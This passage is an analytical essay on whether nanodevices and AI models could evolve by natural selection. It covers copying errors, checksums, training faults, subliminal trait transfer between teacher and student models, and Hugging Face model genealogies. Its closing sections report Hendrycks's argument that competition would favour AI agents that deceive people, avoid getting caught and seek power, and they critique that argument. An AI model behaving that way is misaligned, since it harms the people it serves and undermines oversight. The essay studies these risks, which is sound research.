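Yudkowsky answered that such a fault would hardly affect reproduction. He supposed that a normal device copies itself every 1000 seconds and that a lucky fault leaves a device with one atom fewer to attach, which shortens this to 999.99999 seconds. The variant then completes one extra doubling for every 100 million the others complete, so its numbers relative to theirs grow each generation by a factor of 2 to the power 10^-8, an increase of about 7 parts in a billion.

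Yudkowsky's figure is high for a single atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a replicator of about a billion atoms that Drexler outlined in 1986. If each atom took equally long to place, leaving one out would save a millionth of a second, a tenth of Yudkowsky's figure. But a fault that made an arm skip a whole unnecessary operation could save much more, and Yudkowsky gave no reason why that couldn't happen.

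If each device has a mass of 10^-15 kg, about that of a bacterium, the Earth's mass of 6 × 10^24 kg is enough for 6 × 10^39 of them. One device and its descendants would reach that number after about 132 doublings, which take a day and a half at 1000 seconds each. In that time the variant's share grows by 132 times 7 in a billion, or about one part in a million, so a variant that started as 0.1% of the population would end as 0.1000001%.

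The real number of generations would be higher, because devices surrounded by other devices would run out of material while those at the edge kept replicating. But no line can reproduce more than about once every 1000 seconds. If the spread took a year, there would be time for about 32,000 generations, and the variant's share would grow by at most 0.02% of its starting value.

Things look different if replication continues. Suppose that devices wear out and the population replaces itself every 1000 seconds at a constant size of 6 × 10^39. By the 2s rule, a variant with this advantage has about one chance in 70 million of surviving its early generations. With so many devices, though, even a very rare fault would arise often enough for one variant to get through. After that, its ratio to the others has to grow from one in 6 × 10^39 to one in one, which takes

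ln(6 × 10^39) / (7 × 10^-9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^10

generations, or roughly 420,000 years. The Sun has about five billion years left, enough time for some 12,000 such takeovers one after another.

| Time saved per copy | Growth of the variant's share while devices use up the Earth | Time to reach half the population if replacement continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 seconds | by a factor of 1.000001 | 420,000 years |
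| 10 seconds (1%) | by a factor of 2.5 | 5 months |

A small advantage therefore protects nanodevices only for a limited time. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on replication stopping, which he expected because the devices would run out of matter. He thought that once they had consumed the Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died, because diamond structures last and would need repair only after an asteroid strike. He counted generations by the fraction of the population that is newly made, so if only 1% of devices were replaced every 1000 seconds, the 420,000 years would become 42 million.

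His assumption fits a runaway swarm that has used up its raw materials, but it fits poorly if devices break down often, or if people keep a working population going for centuries and let the devices replace themselves.

Even errors that can be inherited leave little room for cumulative selection. DNA can hold any sequence of letters, and every sequence is copied equally well, whereas a faulty arm can pass on only faults that make it build the same fault into the next device. If few faults do this, the best ones spread and improvement ends. Yudkowsky doubted that such faults could support evolution at all. Their number would depend on the design, and he had earlier asked whether designers had checked their designs against likely mutations.

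### The broken off-switch

One commenter objected that a disaster doesn't require evolution in Yudkowsky's sense, because a single loss of function is enough and nothing complex has to evolve. Suppose builders release devices that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If a mutation in one device leaves its offspring without a working circuit, those offspring keep copying after all the others stop.

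The chance that a copying error disables the switch in some device depends on the number of copies. Suppose that any error in 1000 bits of the text disables the switch and that the devices make 10^20 copies, about 100 tonnes. The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* gives the error rate of bacteria, one per 10^9 letters copied, but not the rate a self-copying nanomachine would need. At one error per 10^9 bits, one copy in a million would have a disabled switch, or 10^14 devices.

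If a 256-bit checksum is added, a changed text passes only if its checksum happens to match the stored one, which has a chance of one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77. The expected number of devices that pass with a changed text falls to 10^-63.

The check doesn't help if the text is correct but the switch is badly built. In 1992 Drexler described a simple assembler that could work with an average of one error per 10^8 building operations, and Freitas and Merkle report that he expected one per 10^15 from mature systems. If building the switch takes 1000 operations and any error disables it, about one switch in 100,000 would fail at the first rate and one in a trillion at the second.

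| Source of the fault | Error rate | Dead switches without a check | Dead switches with a 256-bit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the text | 1 in 10^9 bits | 10^14 | 10^-63 |
| Copying the text | 1 in 10^15 bits | 10^8 | 10^-69 |
| Building the switch | 1 in 10^8 operations | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Building the switch | 1 in 10^15 operations | 10^8 | 10^8 |

Most building faults would do limited damage. A device with a badly built switch still passes on the correct text, so its offspring have working switches and stop when they should. The faulty parent makes about 86 extra devices a day, so their number grows steadily instead of doubling. A runaway requires a fault that devices pass to their offspring, such as an arm that builds defective switches and also builds arms with the same flaw. Nobody knows what fraction of building faults are of this kind, but if it were one in a million, there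 would be about a billion runaway devices at the higher error rate and about 100 at the lower one.

The tiny numbers for the text also depend on a working checker. If the checker is as large as the switch and fails as often, one parent in 100,000 has a defective checker at the higher building error rate. Suppose, pessimistically, that a defective checker approves everything. A runaway line then requires two errors when such a parent copies the text, one that disables the off-switch and one that disables the offspring's own checker. Each occurs in one copy in a million, so the three faults coincide once in 10^17 copies, or about 1000 times in 10^20. This is the weakness identified in the reply about checksums. Full encryption prevents this, because the first error in the text would garble the whole design.

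A better remedy than an off-switch is to make devices depend on something external to copy themselves. A device with a broken off-switch keeps running, but one that needs broadcast instructions or an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature stops when its receiver breaks or its supply runs out. The guidelines of 2000 include both methods, and Freitas and Merkle think that they remove almost any possibility of replication outside an artificial setting. To escape, a device without its own instructions would have to acquire a complete set. The guidelines also list programmed termination dates, which share the weakness of the off-switch if a device with a broken clock keeps running.

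It might be possible to stop a runaway line. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, examined ways replicators might consume living matter and concluded that vigilant monitoring should detect each of these scenarios early enough for defences to work.

### Would builders keep the encryption?

Tim Tyler, another commenter, doubted that builders would accept these constraints. A device with encrypted instructions has to keep decrypting them, and it can't adapt to pathogens or to changes in its environment. He expected these disadvantages to lead eventually to nanodevices that evolve. He noted that bacteria have no such safeguards and that most cause no trouble. He thought other methods would do more for safety, such as constantly releasing fresh devices to crowd out old mutants, or adding a series of new toxins, along with resistance to them, so that each version kills off the previous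 one.

In reply, someone wrote that bacteria cause modern people few problems because the human body is extremely hostile to them. This conflict burdens both sides, since bacteria use much of their energy to survive attacks by other organisms. Fragile nanodevices would avoid starting a similar arms race. Tyler's side could point out that computer viruses had been in such a race with their hosts for about 30 years, yet people had not been persuaded to build machines that kept them out.

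The size of the handicap matters less than where the devices operate. If decryption took up 1% of the copying time, an unencrypted rival would have the advantage shown in the second row of the first table. In a population that kept replacing itself, the descendants of one such rival could make up half the population in about five months. Inside a factory, where people decide how many devices to make, the rival would gain nothing by copying faster. Tyler's objection is therefore strong for devices that compete in the wild, which the guidelines say nobody should build, and weak for others.

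Mutation can't remove the encryption, so someone would have to leave it out on purpose. Drexler and Phoenix thought there was little incentive to build free-living replicators and wanted a ban on dangerous ones. Freitas and Merkle also favoured banning the most dangerous kinds, but conceded that a safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one. They also thought that evolvable hardware, left unchecked, would probably gain abilities faster than centrally planned machinery, and called this a temptation to resist. The 2000 guidelines warn that people will ignore rules they find too restrictive, and that a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves development to the remaining 0.01%.

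## How faithfully are AI models copied?

Yudkowsky could only describe how nanodevices would copy their instructions, but people already copy modest artificial minds every day. A large language model is a program that produces text. Most of what distinguishes one model from another is in its weights, the numbers its developers adjusted during training. People copy a model by copying its file of weights.

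### How a weights file travels

Many developers publish model weights in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes such a file as a short header and the raw numbers, with no program code. The recipient doesn't have to interpret or rebuild anything, so a copy is correct if every bit matches the original.

Servers protect the bits during copying with error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data, typically 8 for every 64, so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber reported in 2009 that 8% of the memory modules in Google's data centres had errors each year. Disks and networks use similar codes.

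Each of these codes protects data on one part of its route, and errors can occur between those parts. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes damaged files at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some had one or two flipped bits in a byte, usually because of bad memory. In others, whole blocks of 64 kilobytes held old data, or part of the file had turned to zeros. Storage errors therefore often damage a whole block, whereas most copying errors in DNA change a single letter.

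The recipient can check the whole route at once with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. For example, the Hugging Face page for Zaynes's 988-megabyte file, *testing_lf / model.safetensors*, displays the hash as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the hash and compare. The forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, about a download that had gone badly wrong, includes a command that compares all the local files with the checksums on the site.

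A hash does the same job as the checksum in a nanodevice, and it also protects against sabotage, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who replaced both the file and its published hash would still go undetected. IBM's *Signature verification* describes an experimental remedy, in which IBM cryptographically signs its model files and users check the signature.

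### Eleven thousand errors, or none

A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. Yudkowsky's figure for DNA was 10^-8 errors per base per generation. At the same rate per bit, each copy of the model would contain about 11,200 errors.

These errors would probably break the model. A widely used 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the size of the number) and seven for the digits. By the formula in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. That bit is 0 in every weight between −1 and 1, which is nearly all of them. One flip in 16 would hit it, so about 700 weights would become enormous, and the output would very likely be nonsense. People carry dozens of new mutations without noticing, but this many errors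 in a weights file would not produce a slightly different model for selection to act on.

Real storage does far better. Makers of ordinary hard drives have long quoted about one uncorrectable read error per 10 terabytes. At that rate, a copy of the model would contain 0.014 errors on average, so about one copy in 70 would be damaged. A drive normally reports such errors, but even if it didn't, the damaged copy would have only a one-in-10^77 chance of passing the hash check, the same as a nanodevice's altered text.

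| Error rate | Expected errors per copy | Damaged copies per trillion, no check | Damaged copies per trillion that pass the hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: 1 in 10^8 | 11,200 | 1 trillion | 10^-65 |
| Hard drive: 1 in 10 terabytes | 0.014 | 14 billion | 10^-67 |

Of a trillion verified copies of a model's file, almost certainly none would be damaged, so Yudkowsky's premise holds for the file. The file also avoids the weakness of the nanodevice's checksum, because a model doesn't contain the program that checks it.

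Many people probably skip the check, but an unnoticed error would still rarely spread far, because most people download a model from its publisher's page and not from one another. Each copy is then made directly from the original, so errors don't build up from copy to copy as they do along a line of descent. Most single errors would also be trivial. A flip in the last of the seven digit bits changes just one of the model's 70 billion weights, by less than 1%.

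However, a matching hash shows only that the copy agrees with the file the publisher hashed. If an error entered the file before then, every later copy contains it and passes the check.

### Faulty arithmetic

Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) weeks or months, and occasionally one of them makes a calculation error without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Xia and colleagues explain that stored data is easier to protect because storage systems commonly use error-correcting codes, while a momentary calculation error leaves nothing to inspect. Error correction protects some parts of the chips, but according to *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* it doesn't protect all of them.

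*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes two industry estimates. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google expected an event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so if all of them ran throughout, that is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports a similar rate from a monitoring system that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since a corrupted calculation doesn't always interrupt the job, but both imply several incidents in any very large training run.

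Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every operation in the same order, so any difference had to come from faulty hardware. The training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch, stayed nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. On one machine, the drift began only after 450 steps.

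In another experiment they fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model from the healthy machine answered 90.8% correctly, while a model from one faulty machine got every question wrong because its loss had jumped shortly before training ended. Most of the other faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more often than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

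The loss doesn't reliably show which errors will last. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations in two small models. The errors that did the most lasting damage were in the numbers that determine which earlier words a model draws on, and they barely changed the loss at first. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that permanent hardware faults can also corrupt training while the loss looks normal. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that recomputing the latest training step whenever a monitor flags a suspicious update effectively limits the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

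A mistake in training is heritable in a simple sense, because it changes the weights before anyone hashes them. Every copy then inherits it, much as all the descendants of one animal can inherit its mutation. But training mistakes are a weak source of variation. They add variation only once per training run, however many copies people make afterwards, and their usual effect is no larger than that of shuffling the training data. A mistake made while a finished model is answering a question changes the answer but not the model's file.

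### Rounded copies

People also make inexact copies on purpose. A model at 16 bits per weight needs expensive hardware, so users often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantisation. At 4 bits, the 140-gigabyte file shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, and each weight can take only 16 values. In the simplest method, the software picks a step size for a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.313, −0.124, 0.048 and 0.702 become 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.7.

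Copying a model at lower precision alters nearly every weight, whereas DNA's error rate would alter 11,200 bits. The changes to the weights are small, though, and the model usually still works. For example, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used a 4-bit copy of Qwen3, a model with 32 billion weights, to write training documents for other models.

Unlike mutations, rounding errors don't accumulate. The same method always gives the same result from the same file, and a second pass with the same steps changes nothing, since 0.3 rounds to 0.3. The smaller file has its own hash, and people can copy it as exactly as the original. Quantisation therefore adds to the Price equation's transmission term only when somebody makes the rounded version. It still creates some variety, because people choose different methods and precisions for the same model.

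### Prompts and notes

Two copies with identical weights can behave differently if they receive different instructions. Operators usually begin every conversation with a system prompt, text that sets the model's role. Some systems also let a model write notes that the software shows it again in later sessions. If an operator starts ten new copies with the first copy's notes, the new copies receive whatever the first one recorded, without any change to the weights.

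The notes are text, so software can copy them as exactly as a weights file. But if each copy of the model rewrites the notes before handing them on, fidelity depends on how well it summarises, and old material may fade, as a company's character does in its spin-offs. A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* anticipated something like this, writing that if nanodevices could communicate, he would worry more about evolution in their software than in their hardware, because software copies itself quickly and accurately.

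### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transmit traits unrelated to the content of the output, an effect they named subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

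The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then had it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times, threw out any reply that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, was fine-tuned on these lists and then asked for its favourite animal, without being given the owl prompt. The researchers trained a control student on lists the same model had written without such a prompt.

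The effect was large for some traits. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher had been prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The lists themselves showed almost no sign of the teacher's preference. A classifier trained to tell a panda-favouring teacher's lists from the control lists scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

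Other results were weaker. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral, a model from another developer, showed almost no effect for any trait. Lists of chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than lists of numbers did.

Skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. The student remained far below the teacher, but a control student stayed at the original 26.6%. A student with a different base model gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against its control's 9.3%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

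Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for this dependence on a common base. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and learns to imitate the teacher's output tends to become more like the teacher in other respects too, even if the output is about something else. A student that starts from different weights would not be expected to. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Qwen students of OLMo teachers named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before, and the largest gain among OLMo students of Qwen teachers was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

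Tang and colleagues later showed that a common starting point isn't necessary, though it makes a very large difference. They trained many students under different settings, mostly with Pythia, a family of small models with versions that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They counted the students that named the target animal more readily than every control student did.

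| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither architecture nor developer (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The numbers in the last two rows are far higher than chance would produce, so some transfer is real. But the gains come only from the students that beat every control. The typical student of an unrelated teacher learned almost nothing about the teacher's favourite animal.

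Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is within one model family. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. In their tests on Qwen, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but it hardly moved or fell with very small and very large ones, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, since a student trained with Qwen's standard prompt named wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without one.

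Tang and colleagues, however, did obtain transfer when they trained all the weights. Their model had 160 million weights and Nief's had about seven billion, so both results may be right. Tang and colleagues also tested a method that is becoming common in industry, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it would have given each next word. Preferences passed to the student with this method too, and a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

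### Inheritance while every file stays exact

Subliminal learning resembles a transmissible assembly error in a nanodevice, because a trait is passed on without any mistake in copying the instructions. In van der Weijden's experiment, the teacher and the control had identical weights and differed only in a prompt. The preference passed from the prompt into the lists of numbers, and then into the student's weights. A hash check would have found no copying errors in the teacher's file before or after the experiment, and would find none in any copy of the student's file.

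The student gets a new weights file, so its trait becomes part of the instructions, whereas a nanodevice's fault never does. The student's change is also much larger, with a preference that rises from 0.06% to 78%, while Yudkowsky's lucky nanodevice differed from the others by one part in 100 million. These experiments didn't test whether the preference makes people copy the student more often.

The channel also introduces errors. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to their teacher's. Such copying preserves part of a trait and introduces new variants, which never happens when a file is copied and verified. Questioning a teacher also doesn't show a developer what it will pass on. In one of Tang's experiments, moving the statements about the favourite animal from the end to the start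 of the teacher's training documents left the teacher about as biased, but it passed on much less of that bias.

These experiments stop after one student, so it is unclear how long such a trait would last. Suppose the Trump-favouring teacher always named Trump, each student trained the next in the same way, and 78% of the preference survived each time. About 29% would then remain after five generations and 8% after ten. In the model of the spin-off companies, this fidelity limits the total improvement from selection to between three and four generations' worth. Since 78% is among the strongest results, most traits would fade faster unless someone selected for them along the way or the training data renewed them.

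Developers can cut most of this inheritance by choosing a teacher with a different base model. Often the teacher and student share a base model, because a company's older model is a convenient teacher for its newer ones, and many people fine-tune the same public model and share the data it generates.

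## Do families of fine-tuned models evolve by natural selection?

Copying a weights file exactly adds no variation, but people often download a public model, fine-tune it on their own data and publish the result, which others then fine-tune. Yudkowsky's nanodevices would not evolve because they would hardly differ from one another. The same argument applies to AI models only if their heritable variation is also negligible. Researchers can check this using public records of which model came from which.

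### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and worked out parentage from the models' tags. A tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" gives the name of the model that the publisher fine-tuned. Other tags mark quantised versions, adapters (small add-ons such as those LoRA produces) and merges, which combine several models into one. The records also include each model's licence, task, languages and downloads. About two thirds of the models also have a model card, which is a free-text description of the model.

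When the researchers took their snapshot, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, and its family tree had reached five generations. The original model had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

Because quantised versions and adapters so rarely have offspring, Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance on fine-tuning links alone. They found 191,072 of these links, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune here has one parent, so these counts imply that about 21% of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, including the 6% that also have a recorded great-grandparent. The remaining four fifths or so descend directly from a model that isn't itself a recorded fine-tune. When the researchers included merges and other derivatives, the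 longest lines of descent had nearly 40 generations.

A small number of parent models must account for a large share of the children. The data contain 119.8 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model.

### What changes between parent and child

The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances, which outnumber the fine-tunes, presumably because they include other derivatives. The task changed in 23%. These rates are very high by the standards of biology.

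Licence changes also tend to go in one direction. For each pair of common licences, the researchers counted how often a parent with one licence had a child with the other, in each direction. They found a prevailing direction in 140 pairs, then looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that agreed with as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering agreed with 132 of the 140, and 84% of all individual changes followed it. If the changes were random, no ordering would fit much more than half of them.

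Google's Gemma licence, first in the ordering, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Gemma's descendants most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such terms. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Developers could also produce this pattern by choosing a familiar licence without reading the parent model's.

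For tasks, 95% of changes followed the best ordering, which runs from extracting features of raw input, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. The researchers hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages of building a machine learning system. Child models also tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to drift towards English alone. Their model cards are about half as long, and roughly 30% of derivative models have cards labelled as generated by software.

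### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues measured the overall resemblance between two models by comparing the words in their records, giving more weight to rare words. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect if children inherit traits. But siblings resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled their parent. The general pattern was the same for six measures of similarity, three applied to the records and three to the model cards.

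Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with models resembling their parents more than their siblings. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of changing a certain trait, and a changed trait takes one of many possible values at random. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time. Two siblings match when neither has changed, which happens 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and hardly ever otherwise. Siblings match less often because two rounds of copying separate them, rather than one.

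Now suppose that every change leads to the same new value. Siblings also match when both have changed, which adds 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. That makes about 75%, still less than the 85% for parent and child. If m is the chance of a change, siblings match more often than parent and child when

(1 − m)² + m² > 1 − m

which is true only if m is more than one half. If nine children in ten replace a parent's long list of languages with English, any two siblings match 82% of the time, while each matches the parent only 10% of the time.

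The sibling result therefore requires both a common direction and, for some parents and some traits, a change that most of the children share. The average rates of 15% and 23% allow this, because nearly all the children of one model may change its licence while the children of another keep their parent's. Software may make some of the shared changes without anyone choosing them. The notes about automatic generation appeared only on fine-tunes and adapters, and Laufer and colleagues trace them to the software people use to make those models. If a tool writes the same words into the records of every model it produces, those models will look alike. Large families also dominate the sample of siblings, since a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs, so the result mostly describes the most popular parents.

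In the Price equation, a change from parent to child that tends to go in the same direction belongs to the transmission term. If every parent had a long model card and the same number of children, and 90% of the children had short cards, short cards would become the majority in one generation even though the selection term was zero. Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to environmental pressures, such as a market for English-language products. A market can affect what developers make or which models other developers choose to build on, and only the second effect is selection.

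### From labels to behaviour

All of these traits are labels, such as the licence, and a child can keep or change them whether or not it behaves like its parent. The records also miss undeclared relationships. For example, two sizes of the same company's model count as unrelated if the company published each as a base model, even if it trained them in much the same way. Changes to the Hugging Face website over the years may also have altered what developers report.

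Descent also leaves traces in models' behaviour. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 305 language models from 153 organisations by their answers to the same 600 prompts, 100 drawn at random from each of six standard test sets. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. They joined each model's 600 lists into one and shortened it with a random projection, a calculation that roughly preserves the distances between lists. The short list is the model's "DNA". The method needs no access to weights, so it also works on models that companies offer only as an online service.

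Wu and colleagues then applied the methods that biologists use to build family trees. The tree followed the order in which models appeared and the industry's shift from one type of architecture to another, and it suggested undocumented relationships. Some families also changed faster than others.

This is better evidence of inheritance than licences are, because it concerns what models do. But the method measures similarity, and two unrelated models may be similar because they learned from the same text or from a third model's answers. The inheritance property that Wu and colleagues prove also follows from their definition of a model's DNA, under which a small change in behaviour makes a small change in DNA. And the tree shows which models are related, but not whether any behaviour helped a model leave more descendants.

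### The seven conditions

Yudkowsky's list of 2007 gives the conditions under which selection can build complex adaptations. For families of fine-tuned models, the evidence supports these verdicts:

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Met |
| Substantial variation in characteristics | Met |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Met |
| Persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction | Unknown |
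| High-fidelity inheritance over a long range | Partly met |
| Frequent birth of a significant fraction of the breeding population | Partly met |
| All of this through many iterations | Partly met |

The models are replicators, although people do the copying.

Fine-tuned models vary a great deal. The records contain 162 kinds of licence and a wide range of tasks, and models of the same family also differ in their weights. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". He means models that all train towards one goal and therefore converge. He proposes adding random changes to the coefficients of a group of models. This makes the models worse on average, but when conditions change unpredictably, one of them may happen to suit the new conditions. In his tests on simple artificial prediction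 problems, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80% of the changes in conditions. On Hugging Face, people train models towards many different goals, so the models vary without random mutation, and the premise that heritable variation is negligible fails for these families.

Reproduction varies even more. If all 1.86 million models count as possible parents, the average number of fine-tuned children is about 0.1 and the variance in relative fitness is about 12,000, compared with 0.25 in the example of the ten parents. This variance measures how much room there is for selection, but much of it may come from luck, publicity and age, and many of the models were too new to have descendants.

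A lasting link between a trait and the number of descendants is the hardest condition to check, because it requires counts of descendants for models with and without the trait. Laufer and colleagues give a few figures that are close to such counts. Models with a DOI, a permanent reference number like those on scientific papers, had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. They suggest that a DOI makes a model more visible and trustworthy, or that people prefer models that are already popular and well documented. But a child doesn't inherit its parent's DOI, so selection can't build on it.

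A model's download count may also be a poor guide to how many descendants it has. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, while the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, which generates images from text. People who want to use a model seem to look for different things than people who want to build on one.

A clearer link is that fine-tunes have far more offspring than quantised versions do. But this compares two ways of making a derivative and doesn't show which fine-tunes do better than others. Even a strong correlation between, say, licence and number of children would be hard to interpret, because a company often gives a whole series of models the same licence, and developers may choose a model because they know the company. Under the Price equation, the licence's gain would still count as selection. But the correlation would vanish if the company changed its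 licence, and Yudkowsky's condition requires a lasting correlation.

Fine-tuned models inherit traits well over one generation, but it is doubtful that they do over many. At a loss of 15% per generation, about half of all lines would still have the original licence after four generations. If a useful trait faded at that rate, the limit in the model of the spin-off companies would be 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 generations' worth of improvement. For tasks, the limit would be 3.3. A single trait could still spread at the 15% rate. By Eigen's reasoning, a type that passes itself on 85% of the time persists if it leaves more than 1.18 times as many children as its rivals, which is a small advantage compared with the differences in the data. An adaptation with ten parts, each with the same 15% chance of loss, would need about five times as many children as its rivals. These figures are for labels,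 and behaviour may fade faster or more slowly. Exact copying of files also lets developers go back to any published ancestor and start again, which animal breeders can't do.

New fine-tunes appear all the time, but at most 21% of them have been fine-tuned further, and new models don't replace old ones. People can keep fine-tuning a base model for as long as its file is online. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then fast, and then levelled off.

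These families have gone through few generations so far. Most fine-tunes are one generation from a base model, while a mutation with a 3% advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread. For a new type to take over a population of this size (191,072) in 40 generations, it would have to leave about 1.8 times as many descendants as its rivals in every generation. That is possible because reproduction is so uneven, but the deepest line in the data is only long enough for one such takeover. One-step selection can easily happen in these families, but cumulative selection has had little time.

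### Hendrycks's argument for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI systems whether or not people intend it. He writes mainly about future AI agents, which act with little supervision. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates.

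He expects variation because there will probably be many AI agents instead of one. Armies, companies and private users will adapt general models to their different needs. Groups of different models also tend to make more accurate decisions than one model alone, which gives people another reason to keep several.

He considers the second condition, which he calls retention, easy to meet. Developers build new versions from old ones, AIs may imitate earlier AIs, and even a model trained from scratch reuses an older model's architecture and data. He points out that the Price equation requires only some similarity between generations, not exact copying.

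Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters for evolution, not their length. He imagines AIs that develop their own successors and make hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. He thinks inheritance would continue despite such rapid change because each version would still resemble the one before it.

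Hendrycks is right that selection can act under these conditions. But any similarity at all satisfies the second one, so they are much weaker than Yudkowsky's seven. If each version keeps 95% of the gains so far, the total can't exceed 19 generations' worth of selection, however many generations there are. Resemblance between successive versions therefore doesn't show that selection could build up a complex trait. The AIs would have to pass on the trait itself almost perfectly, even while they changed in other ways. Ordinary software can do this, since a programmer can leave one part alone while rewriting the rest. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that many abilities share, which makes it harder to know what has survived.

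Hendrycks worries about selfish traits, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, even without selfish intent. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better and will tend to spread. He adds that a product can spread by looking useful as well as by being useful, which would reward deception. He expects this process to favour agents that deceive people and seek power, and he thinks competition between companies and between countries will weaken efforts to prevent it.

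None of the traits in the Hugging Face study is directly related to selfishness. A drift towards English, for example, doesn't make a model selfish. The trend towards thinner documentation comes closest, because it makes models harder to check, but developers may just be saving effort.

### More and less Darwinian processes

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions set only a minimum. They rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Among other things, a population is more typically Darwinian when its members copy themselves more faithfully and their success depends more on their own features than on accident. The same is true when only certain cells in the body reproduce, as in most animals, and when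 the fitness landscape is smooth, meaning that small changes to an organism make small differences to its success.

Most computer viruses are a marginal case in this scheme because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate, so selection has no new types to act on. Boudry and Friederich also mention empires, which grow or shrink according to their strengths but have no clear moment of reproduction.

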